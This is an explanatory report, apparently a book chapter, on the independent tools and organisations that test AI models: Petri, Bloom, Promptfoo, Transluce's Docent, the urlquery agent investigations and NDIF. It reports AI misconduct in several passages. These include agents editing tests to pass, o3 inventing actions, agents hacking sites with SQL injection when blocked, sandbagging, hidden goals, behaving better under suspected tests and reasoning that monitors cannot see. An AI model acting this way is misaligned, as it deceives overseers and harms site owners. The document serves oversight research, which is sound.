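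One test of Bloom compared models secretly instructed to behave in ten unusual ways with the same models without the instructions. Bloom told the two apart for nine of the ten behaviors. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as much. Instructed quirks are probably easier to detect than subtle habits learned in training, so a tool like Bloom should at least pass this test.

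Petri 3.0, which Anthropic announced together with the handover, connects to Bloom and separates the auditor's code from the target's, so that testers can change one without rewriting the other. The auditor's inventions often look artificial, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. To make tests more realistic, Meridian Labs' add-on *Dish* runs the target inside real programming assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, with their normal instructions and tools.

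There is some evidence that real materials make Petri's audits more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. When a Petri transcript was set beside a transcript of ordinary use, the rate at which it passed for the real one rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. A perfect imitation would score 50%. The targets cheated on their programming tasks about as often as before, so the artificial versions may not have distorted the measured rate of cheating much.

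Because the companies distribute these assistants to the public, outsiders can use Dish to test them, but not to test an agent that a company runs only internally.

### Meridian Labs and the maintainers of Inspect

Anthropic said it handed Petri over so that the tool "remains independent of any AI lab" and people across the industry see its results as neutral and credible. It compared the move to its donation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, to the Linux Foundation. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and IT Brief New Zealand pointed out that the company was giving up direct control of part of its testing process.

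Control of Petri matters because its owner chooses the default scenarios and decides what counts as bad behaviour. Anthropic thinks current models generally shouldn't report wrongdoing on their own initiative, since they often misunderstand what they see. Someone who wanted models to report serious crimes would rank them differently. A company that sells one of those models shouldn't decide which behaviour counts as bad.

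Whether Meridian is a neutral owner is hard to judge from what it and Anthropic have published about Petri. J.J. Allaire co-founded Meridian Research Labs, a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, in 2025, according to the online biography *Joseph J. Allaire*. He had led the development of Inspect as an engineer at the UK institute, and is a visiting researcher at its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Meridian's guides to Petri and Dish name Meridian's board or funders. If Meridian got most of its money from Anthropic, it would not be independent in practice. Its tax returns should eventually show its directors and total income, but US charities can usually withhold donors' names from the public copies.

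Meridian's guide credits the current Petri to Meridian and the UK institute's Red Team, who built on Anthropic's earlier work. It doesn't indicate whether Anthropic staff still contribute. Their help might be welcome, since HD Moore complained that companies using Metasploit contributed nothing back. But people who rely on Petri's scores should be able to find out who approves changes to the scenarios and scoring instructions, and where those people work.

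Inspect has also changed hands, though less completely. The older edition of its guide lists only the UK institute as Inspect's creator, while the current one lists the institute and Meridian as joint developers. The code is still in a UK government account on GitHub. Inspect is therefore less vulnerable to one agency's paperwork than the CVE list was, but the same small group of people is behind both Inspect and Petri.

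The companion library of tests, Inspect Evals, has different maintainers and less secure funding. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes how the library's organisers recruited groups of volunteers to keep up with the large number of new tests. In a funding request on Manifund, a site where projects ask for donations, the organisers said they expected £53,000 from the UK institute for three months' work. The budget had shrunk because the contract now had to cover 20% value-added tax. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, says in *Inspect Evals* that it now maintains the library and accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Other people can report a faulty test and upload logs showing the problem. This policy gives reviewers fewer changes to check, but the library loses some of the free help that allowed it to grow.

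An independent programmer who writes software for Inspect also sought donations on Manifund, asking for "another 10k" to cover the next month while still looking for long-term funding. Meridian had based parts of two of its own packages on the programmer's work. Before the Heartbleed bug was discovered, OpenSSL was similarly short of funding even though other software relied on it.

### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

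On 9 March, two months before Anthropic gave Petri away, its main competitor, OpenAI (2026), announced that it was buying Promptfoo, a company whose open-source software tests AI applications for jailbreaks, data leaks and similar weaknesses. The price is undisclosed, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026).

Promptfoo was two years old and had 23 employees. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote that more than 350,000 developers had used the software and that 130,000 used it each month. They promised that it would stay open source and that the team would keep maintaining it and supporting models from many providers. OpenAI also promised to keep building the open-source project while putting Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. Neither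 announcement names the software's licence, but The Next Web reported in *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* that OpenAI had committed to keeping the current one.

Martin Roesch made a similar promise about Snort's engine, and the engine stayed free, but users had to pay to get new rules promptly. OpenAI could likewise keep every promise and still release its best new tests in Frontier first. It could also be slow to support a competitor's latest model. Nothing in the announcements suggests that it plans to do either. But companies can use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with others, and OpenAI now has a financial interest in the results.

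Promptfoo's users can fork it if things go badly. The project has had more than 248 contributors, The Next Web reports, so people who know the code might join a fork, but the full-time team is joining OpenAI.

### Paying AI companies to test AI companies

A nonprofit that owns Petri may still need an AI company's permission to run it, because testers normally access the auditor and judge models through the same commercial interfaces as any other customer. In Meridian's own example, Claude models fill both roles and an OpenAI model is the target.

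The default set has more than 170 seeds. At 30 turns each, a full test of one model takes over 5,000 turns, and each turn needs at least one reply from the auditor and one from the target. That can mean more than 10,000 paid requests before judging begins. Meridian says a test takes a few hours and calls the cost "non-trivial". Using several auditors and judges, as Anthropic did in January 2026, makes the result more trustworthy but multiplies the cost. The companies could give testers free usage, as they do for METR, but they could also withdraw it.

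AI companies also control what testers may do. Meridian warns that providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests, but testers have to generate some to see whether a model cooperates with them. The auditor model may also refuse to play its role. Gupta and colleagues give each of Bloom's models background about the research, partly to prevent such refusals.

Companies can remove a testing method by changing their product. Petri's auditor used to write the opening words of the target's reply and see how the target continued, a technique called prefilling. Meridian has switched this off by default because many frontier models no longer allow it. The companies may have had good reason, since prefilling is also a way to jailbreak a model, but testers had no say in the decision.

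### How far judge models agree with people

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if a judge ranks the transcripts in exactly the same order as the people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75.

Those are good results, but a judge can rank transcripts correctly and still score them too high or too low. If a judge scored every transcript two points lower than a person would, the correlation would be perfect, but a transcript that a person gave an 8 would get a 6 and fall below Bloom's threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently on low and high scores, and the researchers found no systematic pattern in the few serious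 disagreements. Still, 40 transcripts is a small sample for 12 behaviours, and the people who scored them had built the tool.

Other judges did less well. GPT-5 often gave the same transcript different scores when asked again, while the Claude models were very consistent. Gupta and colleagues say the Claude judges probably did best partly because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying those models' mistakes. Instructions written for GPT-5 might close some of the gap. A consistent judge could still be unfair if it favoured its own company's style of answer every time.

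The model that runs the conversation can matter as much as the judge. In one of Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the target had instructions to become more and more cheerful. Its average score was only about one point higher than the ordinary model's when GPT-5 ran the conversations, but about six points higher when other models did. The target and the judge were the same throughout, so a tester who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the target differed little from the ordinary model.

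Open-weight models would free testers from some of this dependence. Inspect can already run them locally, where no company can block the account, raise the price or withdraw the version that produced last year's scores. But in Gupta and colleagues' comparison, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b appeared less suitable as a judge, or at least in need of much more guidance. That comparison is a year old and used instructions tuned to Claude, so it is weak evidence about the open-weight models of late 2026. A nonprofit could find out whether an open-weight judge is good enough for a particular test by having people mark a few hundred transcripts and comparing several models' marks with theirs. It would have to pay for the human markers and the hardware. It would also still depend on an AI company to train the judge, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b.

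## Transluce: a nonprofit that builds tools for reading AI behaviour

Inspect and Petri can produce thousands of transcripts in an afternoon, more than anyone will read. Transluce, a nonprofit in San Francisco, builds software that uses AI models to search such transcripts, look for rare misbehaviour, and describe what happens inside other models. It has also used AI models to test how chatbots treat people in a mental health crisis, and has searched public web records for AI agents breaking into websites. Much of this work did not need any AI company's permission.

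### The plan of 2024

Jacob Steinhardt, who leads an AI safety group at UC Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce in October 2024. In their launch letter, they said they planned to build open-source tools, show publicly that they worked on open-weight models, and then help AI companies and governments bring their internal assessments up to the same standard. The tools would use AI because AI systems produce too much data for people to examine unaided.

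Transluce released its first tools with the letter. One was a large set of automatically written descriptions of neurons, the units inside a model. An explainer model takes passages that strongly activate a neuron and generates a description, such as "Indian cities". A second model uses the description to predict where the neuron will activate in other text, and the accuracy of that prediction measures the quality of the description. Another tool, Monitor, shows which groups of neurons are active while a model answers.

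A reader of the letter used Monitor to investigate why Llama, Meta's open-weight model, had answered that "berry" contains no r's. The active neurons included groups for currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those groups, Llama correctly answered two. One corrected answer is weak evidence about how Llama spells, but the reader found a plausible cause and tested it without Meta's help.

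In April 2025, Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, which persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users. This departed from Transluce's planned order, since its main study of open-weight models came out two months later. Transluce says its software was also used in the pre-release safety analysis of Claude 4.

By December 2026 Transluce had built many tools and publicly tried several of them on open-weight models. It has only partly extended this work to closed models. Transluce regularly tests their replies, advises the EU's AI Office as a contractor, and has agreed to a six-week pilot inside OpenAI. But its tools for studying a model's internals still need activations, which the companies keep private. One of these tools, the Predictive Concept Decoder, turns activations into a short list of concepts and answers questions from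 the list. Transluce demonstrated it on a small Llama model. Its *Research* page lists an August 2026 report on scaling a similar method to models with a trillion parameters, so model size is becoming less of an obstacle than access to activations.

### How Docent reads transcripts

An agent can score zero on a test because it can't do the task, because the task refers to a file that doesn't exist, or because its tools crashed. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented a tool for telling these cases apart in minutes. The tool also searches for faults in the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and passes it the results.

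Docent first has to convert the transcripts to a common format, since every testing program saves them differently. According to Transluce's documentation, Docent has ready-made connections to some programs and an agent that writes a conversion script for others. It stores the converted transcripts as a collection of runs, each with its messages and metadata, such as the model's name and the score.

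The user then builds an analysis plan from two kinds of step, described in Transluce's *Analysis Plans*. A query step selects or counts runs by fixed rules, so it gives the same result every time. A reading step sends the selected material to a language model with a question. Suppose a tester has 2,000 runs in which agents had to repair a program until it passed some tests, and suspects that some agents edited the tests instead. A query step picks out the 800 successful runs. A reading step then has the model check each run separately for whether the agent changed the tests. If the model flags 60 runs, another reading step can group them by what the agent did, such as deleting a test or rewriting the expected answer.

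The interface shows the inputs, the prompt and the output of every step. Readers who doubt one of the 60 answers can open the transcript and look for the edit, and if they doubt the question itself, they can reword it and run the plan again. This is an advantage over a report that only states a percentage.

In one published investigation, Transluce used Docent to explain why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on Terminal-Bench, a test of tasks at a computer's command line. Both models had the same scaffold. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page on which Transluce presents its work, the newer model did worse because it ran out of time in 49% of its attempts, compared with 29% for the older one, and the instructions never mentioned a time limit.

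Transluce concluded that the time-outs explained the drop. That is plausible, because the newer model timed out on 20 more of its 100 attempts, and the gap would disappear if it would have completed about a third of those with more time. But agents probably run out of time more often on hard tasks, which they might have failed anyway. Rerunning the test with a longer limit would settle the question. Even if the time-outs explain the drop, a customer waiting for the result might well count slowness as poor performance.

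### Searching for rare behaviour

Docent can only find what is in the transcripts. A behaviour that appears once in 100,000 replies will probably be missing from a test of 1,000, though it would appear every day in a product with millions of users.

Transluce trains models, which it calls investigator agents, to write prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version. It got harmful replies for every request in a subset of AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. In a test of eliciting false statements, it succeeded 85% of the time. Many of its prompts were jailbreaks, however, and a model that misbehaves when attacked may behave well with ordinary users.

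A later study, *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, required realistic prompts. The tester describes a behaviour in ordinary language, the investigator writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge model scores the reply. Reinforcement learning then trains the investigator on those scores. When the behaviour is rare, almost every early prompt scores zero, so the investigator has little to learn from.

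The study's solution is the propensity bound, or PRBO, a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's replies meet the description. The standard way to construct a bound of this kind is to take replies from a helper that produces the behaviour readily, and then correct for how unlikely the target model was to write them. In its basic form:

```
log P(x)  ≥  E[ log s(x,y) + log p(y|x) − log q(y|x) ]
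```

Here x is the prompt and y is a reply. The judge gives the reply a score s(x,y) between 0 and 1. The target model gives that reply with probability p(y|x), and the helper gives it with probability q(y|x). E is the average over the helper's replies. P(x), the quantity of interest, is the average score of the target's own replies to the prompt. If the judge gives only 0 or 1, P(x) is the probability of the behaviour.

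Suppose only two replies to a prompt show the behaviour. The target gives one with probability 0.0001 and the other with probability 0.0003, so P(x) is 0.0004, or once in 2,500 replies. A helper that writes each of them half the time gives a bound of about 0.00035. If the helper wrote the second reply three times as often as the first, as the target does, the bound would be exactly 0.0004. With either helper, the investigator can rank this prompt above one with a bound of 0.00001 without collecting thousands of ordinary replies. In a small sample, both prompts would nearly always score zero.

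Transluce ran the search on the open-weight models Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. It found behaviours nobody had reported before, including models that encouraged self-harm in reply to ordinary-looking messages. Transluce also used investigators trained this way in a demonstration audit of an open-weight model, for which policy experts chose the behaviours. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce treats most such findings as behavioural flaws, separately from the security vulnerabilities that it reports to the developer in advance.

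The bound applies to the prompts the investigator found and doesn't measure how often real users write similar ones. It can also be higher than the true rate if the judge scores harmless replies as harmful. The formula needs p(y|x), the probability that the target gives to a reply somebody else wrote. Anyone can calculate that for an open-weight model, but companies often don't supply it for closed ones. An outsider can still try the finished prompts on a closed model and count the bad replies, but that again requires a very large sample.

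### The mental health evaluation

In August 2026 Transluce published a test of how AI models respond to people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It covered 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026 by eight developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. AI models played 157 simulated users, many designed to be difficult. The test produced more than 50,000 conversations, about four for each pairing of user and model, each with about 20 messages.

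Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the rest, such as helping with fiction about suicide, are less clear-cut.

Recent models did much better than older ones. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they directed users to human support more often. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The remaining failures mostly occurred when a user presented the situation as a practical task. For example, many models still helped with farewell notes, sometimes while urging the user to seek help. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* reports that Chinese models did worse overall.

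Most of this work needed no cooperation from the companies, because outsiders can pay to run simulated conversations through a company's developer interface (API). But most people use chatbots through apps, which may add instructions and safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the two. Apart from showing banners that point users to help, the apps were not generally safer than the API. This is reassuring for evaluators who can test only the API, at least on this subject and for these three companies. The comparison excludes the oldest models, which are no longer available in the apps.

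OpenAI and Anthropic also supplied information that no outsider could have collected. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported that they scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, without the conversations themselves. Transluce used the patterns to make the simulated users more lifelike. It has published the resulting dataset, but readers have to trust the companies' description of their users' chats. The simulated users may also resemble people who use ChatGPT and Claude more than people who use DeepSeek.

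The judges are another possible source of error. In a similar project, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues found that a majority of the human experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. If guessing would have produced agreement half the time, that is two-thirds of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. That error rate could easily obscure a difference between two models at 10% and 15%, but it could hardly explain the fall from around 75% to a few per cent. Transluce checked its own judges with human labels, among other methods. It also published the transcripts and marking guides, so a psychiatrist who doubts a score can read the conversation behind it.

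The 157 user profiles are now public and may end up in training data, so Transluce will need new ones to compare next year's models fairly.

### Tracing AI agents through public records

Transluce's investigation of runaway agents needed even less from the companies. The website urlquery.net scans web addresses for security threats by opening each page on the user's behalf. An AI agent with restricted internet access can misuse such a service to fetch a page it can't reach directly. Many of the scans leave a public record.

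Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, searched these records and released a dataset of tens of thousands of requests that apparently came from agents. In one sequence, from 6 March 2026, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics asked for the data directly, then tried a service that converts web pages to text, and finally packed a small program into a web address. Thousands of requests used this last technique from mid-April.

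The agents tried to break into three sites that held the data they were looking for: the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. Their attempts on the library included SQL injection, which means entering database commands in a field meant for ordinary text. Nobody seems to have asked them to hack anything. They were looking up facts and turned to hacking when normal requests failed.

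Cable and colleagues linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to a group of agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged as its own, because the targets, methods and timing matched. They did not make that link for New Mexico. They also found similar requests from November 2025, but were less confident that the same agents had sent them.

On the day Cable and colleagues published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. This supports the investigation's main finding but also shows what public records can miss. Cable and colleagues had seen only attempts that appeared to fail, and had warned that they couldn't rule out successful ones elsewhere. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, spent 48 hours examining public data about the same activity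 and found that the agents had accessed staging environments, which are test copies of websites. They added that some of the agents' methods had left records erased or inaccessible, so nobody could use public information alone to rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data.

A week later, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) added evidence from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that agents had used in a similar way. They reported crude, failed attempts by agents to hack the US Department of Education's civil rights data site and Library and Archives Canada. They found no case in which agents had obtained non-public information.

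Public records also reveal little about why an agent acted as it did. To learn that, investigators need its instructions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research had to work at OpenAI for six days to study the agents' reasoning. OpenAI could redact their report, but no company could redact the urlquery findings, because no company had supplied the data.

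### What Transluce has opened to outsiders

Transluce calls its tools open source in its launch letter and its fundraising appeal, but neither names a licence. The history of Nessus shows why the licence matters. Anyone who plans to depend on Docent should check which licence applies and whether it covers the whole program, including the interface for checking results. Transluce also runs Docent as an online service. Evaluators with confidential transcripts may be unable to upload them there, and would then need to run their own copy.

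| Work | What Transluce has released | What an outsider still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Docent | Software described as open source; an online version | Transcripts, and a language model to read them |
| Neuron descriptions | The descriptions, with over 12,000 downloads | Weights or activations for any other model |
| Mental health evaluation | Transcripts, scores, user profiles and marking guides | The testing software; the companies' chat records |
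| Agent investigations | Records of the web scans | The agents' instructions and reasoning |

Schwettmann told Axios in August that Transluce planned to open-source the mental health testing software by the end of 2026. Others can already rebuild much of it from the profiles and marking guides.

Transluce reports that more than 25 organisations have used Docent, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and the hedge fund Bridgewater. But a tool can have thousands of users and no outsider able to maintain it, as was the case with OpenSSL. Outsiders have contributed more visibly to the agent investigations. Several of the lead investigators work at the security company Corridor or at MIT, and Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page includes posts by volunteers. One of these, from October, describes models from MiniMax, Zhipu and SpaceXAI trying to get around website restrictions during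 public benchmark runs.

If Transluce stopped maintaining Docent, evaluators could switch to Inspect Scout. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes this open-source tool, which does much the same job and comes from the government institute that created Inspect. Evaluators can also use each tool to check patterns they find with the other.

### Whether customers could pay for the public work

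In its fundraising appeal, Transluce set a target of $11 million for the year and said earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding. It hopes to turn that revenue into "a sustainable business". If sales brought in $2.2 million, a fifth of an $11 million budget, they would have to grow fivefold to cover the whole budget.

Companies that run AI agents have a reason to pay for Docent, because they want to know why their agents fail. Their money could also help independent evaluators by funding improvements equally useful to both, such as faster search or better grouping of results. OpenSSL's support contracts similarly paid for fixes that everyone received.

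Relying on customers is a problem for work that none of them would commission, such as a report on failed attempts to hack a library in New Mexico. The companies most able to pay for Docent also include those whose agents might appear in the next report. Transluce may accept payment from AI developers, though its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports no revenue from them as organisations in 2025 and no paid evaluations by November 2026. Pressure from customers would probably first affect which projects Transluce chooses. An engineer who spends a month on a feature for a large client can't spend it reading public web records, and nobody outside Transluce would notice that an investigation was never done.

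Transluce acknowledges this, and wants long-term donations so that it can put the public interest first when "commercial incentives diverge". It planned to spend 15% of the money it was raising on evaluating new models and urgent public risks, which would be about $1.65 million if it reached its target. A donor could reasonably ask Transluce to protect that sum from commercial demands and to publish each year how it spent the money.

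### Errors that a human check can miss

A language model that reads transcripts can flag problems that aren't there or miss real ones, and Docent protects users much better against the first mistake than the second. Suppose an agent cheats in 50 of 10,000 runs. The model reading the transcripts catches 45 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the other runs, which is 199. Fewer than one in five of its 244 flags are correct. A person who reads all 244 transcripts will find the false flags in a day or two and discard them.

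The five missed cases are much harder to find, because they are among 9,756 transcripts that nobody has a reason to open. A person who read 200 of those at random would most likely find none. Evaluators can plant a few known examples of cheating and count how many the reader catches, but the planted examples may be more obvious than the real ones.

Software that investigates without a fixed question can miss even more. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from Anthropic, describes a test in which an AI investigator examined a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The investigator found the goal in 13% of its attempts under realistic conditions. It often failed because it fixed on an early theory and didn't look further. Combining the findings of many investigators raised the figure to 42%. The test used AI models from 2025, and newer ones may do better,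 but failing to find anything suspicious still doesn't show that a model is safe.

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, July 2026) sets out a plan to train models specially for this work. These models would learn from many experiments on another model and then answer questions about that model, such as whether it has a goal it wouldn't admit to. Steinhardt wants answers that people can "justifiably trust". This is hard to achieve because, as with FAR.AI's probes, researchers know the right answer only when they planted the goal themselves.

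Better readers also wouldn't help outsiders examine transcripts they never receive. AI companies run agents internally on their own code and research, sometimes with unreleased models, and they keep the records. Docent could search those records as easily as any others, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use it. When a company's own staff run the search, they decide what to look for and whether to share the results outside the company.

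## The National Deep Inference Fabric: studying model internals from outside

A model may infer that it is probably being tested and behave well as a result, without mentioning this in its output. Its activations can still contain signs of that inference. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US government-funded research facility, lets researchers read and change the activations of large open-weight models on shared computers. NDIF can't do this for closed models because the companies keep the weights. In 2026, AVERI and Google DeepMind tested secure hardware that might eventually let outsiders study closed models this way too.

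### Models that suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some models before companies release them. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, gives this figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

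Suppose a model cheats on 10% of real tasks but on 1% of tasks it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test in 96% of an evaluator's scenarios, the evaluator will measure a cheating rate of about 1.4% (0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10%). If it suspects a test in 29% of them, the measured rate will be about 7.4%, much closer to the true 10%.

Anthropic reported a figure of about 29% for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, on its main set of behavioural tests. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, suspicion was especially common in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with little supervision. A misleadingly good result would be most dangerous in those tests.

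A model's suspicion that it is being tested does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless, and Anthropic trains Claude to do that. The blogger cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company has published almost nothing about how much suspicion changes what Mythos 5.2 does. Anthropic has published how often suspicion seems to affect a decision. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the suspicion to a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. People with only black-box access could not have made this measurement and cannot check it.

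Written reasoning used to give outsiders a partial substitute for internal readings, but it is becoming a worse one, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing out any working, including ones that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing anything down may also be able to plan an evasion that way. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

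Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise a test could appear harmless during an evaluation and act differently afterwards. It expects this to become harder to detect, because more capable models will probably be better at hiding that they have recognised a test.

### The argument for white-box access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the first full case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor who can only send prompts finds a failure by happening to try a prompt that triggers it, and learns little about why it occurred or which other prompts would cause it. An auditor with the weights can calculate gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would change the output. A program can then use the gradients to search for inputs that produce a harmful reply, which is usually much faster than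 guessing.

An auditor with the weights can also alter the activations. This may bring out behaviour that the model is capable of but none of the tested prompts trigger. Training the model a little further can bring back abilities that its safety training had only suppressed. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to see documents, training data and internal test results as well, and to state in every report what access they had received. To address companies' worries about theft, they suggested safeguards such as contracts, secure rooms on the company's premises, and interfaces that let an auditor run white-box tests without copying the weights.

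The companies largely kept their existing practices. A year later, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) noted that outsiders still did most of their assessments with black-box access.

Casper and colleagues relied mainly on academic studies of separate techniques and had no experiment in which auditors examined the same model with and without its internals. Researchers have since run such experiments by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it. In the hidden-objective game that Goyal and colleagues cite, three teams that had both the weights and the training data found the objective, and a fourth team that had only an interface did not.

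AISI ran a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A red team trained five models, some of which did badly on evaluations but performed normally under a hidden condition, while the others were decoys that did not sandbag. The red team also gave models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team then tried to identify the sandbaggers, and the researchers studied ten detection methods.

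*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found that prompting the models to do their best was unreliable. Training them briefly on the task worked much better, and a single correct example was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance. But the training sometimes improved the honest models too. If one model's score rises from 30% to 70% after training and another's rises from 30% to 45%, the auditor has to decide whether the second model was sandbagging or learned from the example.

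The sandbagging result supports letting auditors train a model, which a company can allow without revealing any activations. The best evidence for reading activations is still FAR.AI's experiment with identical denials, though the researchers had planted the hidden goal. Goyal and colleagues' probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies, so an auditor with access to the activations may still miss what is wrong.

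### How a researcher uses NDIF

Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each they fill 810 gigabytes, so running the model takes at least eleven of the 80-gigabyte chips that AI laboratories commonly use. Anyone may download the weights, but few university departments have the hardware to do much with them.

NDIF loads the model once and lets many people experiment on the same copy, as NDIF's *The Fabric* explains. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free, open-source Python library from the same team. An NNsight program specifies a layer of the model and what to read or change there. NDIF runs those instructions when the model's computation reaches that layer and sends back only the values the researcher asked to keep.

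Suppose a researcher wants to know where in the model the answer to a simple question takes shape. In simplified form, the program might be:

```
from nnsight import LanguageModel
model = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-405B")

with model.trace("The Colosseum is in the city of", remote=True):
    rome = model.model.layers[60].output[0][:, -1].save()

with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", remote=True):
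    model.model.layers[60].output[0][:, -1] = rome
    answer = model.lm_head.output[:, -1].argmax().save()

print(model.tokenizer.decode(answer))
```

The first block runs the model on the sentence about the Colosseum and saves the activation at the last word, about halfway through the model's 126 layers. The second block runs the model on the sentence about the Eiffel Tower and replaces the activation at the same place with the saved one. The last lines pick the model's most likely next word and print it. The setting `remote=True` sends the work to NDIF, so the researcher doesn't have to download the 810-gigabyte model. The saved activation is only 16,384 numbers, or about 32 kilobytes.

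Without the copied activation, the model should continue the second sentence with "Paris". If it now answers "Rome", the copied activation already contained the city and overrode the information in the second sentence. If it still answers "Paris", the later layers probably derived the city from the words "Eiffel Tower". The researcher can repeat the experiment at other layers to find roughly where the answer becomes fixed.

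The same method can test how suspecting a test affects a model's behaviour. The researcher collects activations while the model reads tasks that look like tests and tasks that look like ordinary work, then subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction that roughly represents "this is a test". The researcher then removes that direction while the model does a task in which it could cheat. If it cheats more often, its earlier good behaviour probably depended partly on suspecting a test. A careful researcher would also remove a random direction of the same size for comparison, since any damage to the activations can change behaviour. This is close to the measurement that cheema wants from Anthropic, and anyone can attempt it on an open-weight model.

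### NDIF's funding and users

Northeastern University in Boston leads NDIF. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant for it in 2024. The award record, copied in HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, shows that NSF had committed $6.19 million by August 2025 and that the project runs until 30 April 2028. Part of the grant pays for training researchers, in partnership with a network of 63 universities and colleges. NDIF also uses the DeltaAI supercomputer in Illinois and computing time from the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme for researchers, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

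NDIF is free to use. Its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* counts more than 100 universities and labs and more than 1,000 research citations, but doesn't say how many active users there are. The largest model NDIF advertises is Llama 3.1 405B. Others include OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and an image generator, and researchers can ask NDIF to load other models, including training checkpoints.

NDIF is in some ways well placed to examine AI companies because none of its main funding comes from them and it has no product to sell them. But it depends on one government agency, as the CVE list does, and its grant has an end date. About $2.8 million of the announced money was still uncommitted in August 2025. Suricata's foundation began with a similar federal grant and later found paying members because security vendors needed its software for their products. But NDIF's users are mostly academics,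 who have little money, and the companies that could pay can already study their own models.

If the grant ended without a replacement, NNsight would still work on researchers' own machines, and someone could continue developing the code. Work on small models would suffer little, but experiments on the largest ones would again be limited to people who can pay for the many chips they require.

### Neuronpedia and Gemma Scope

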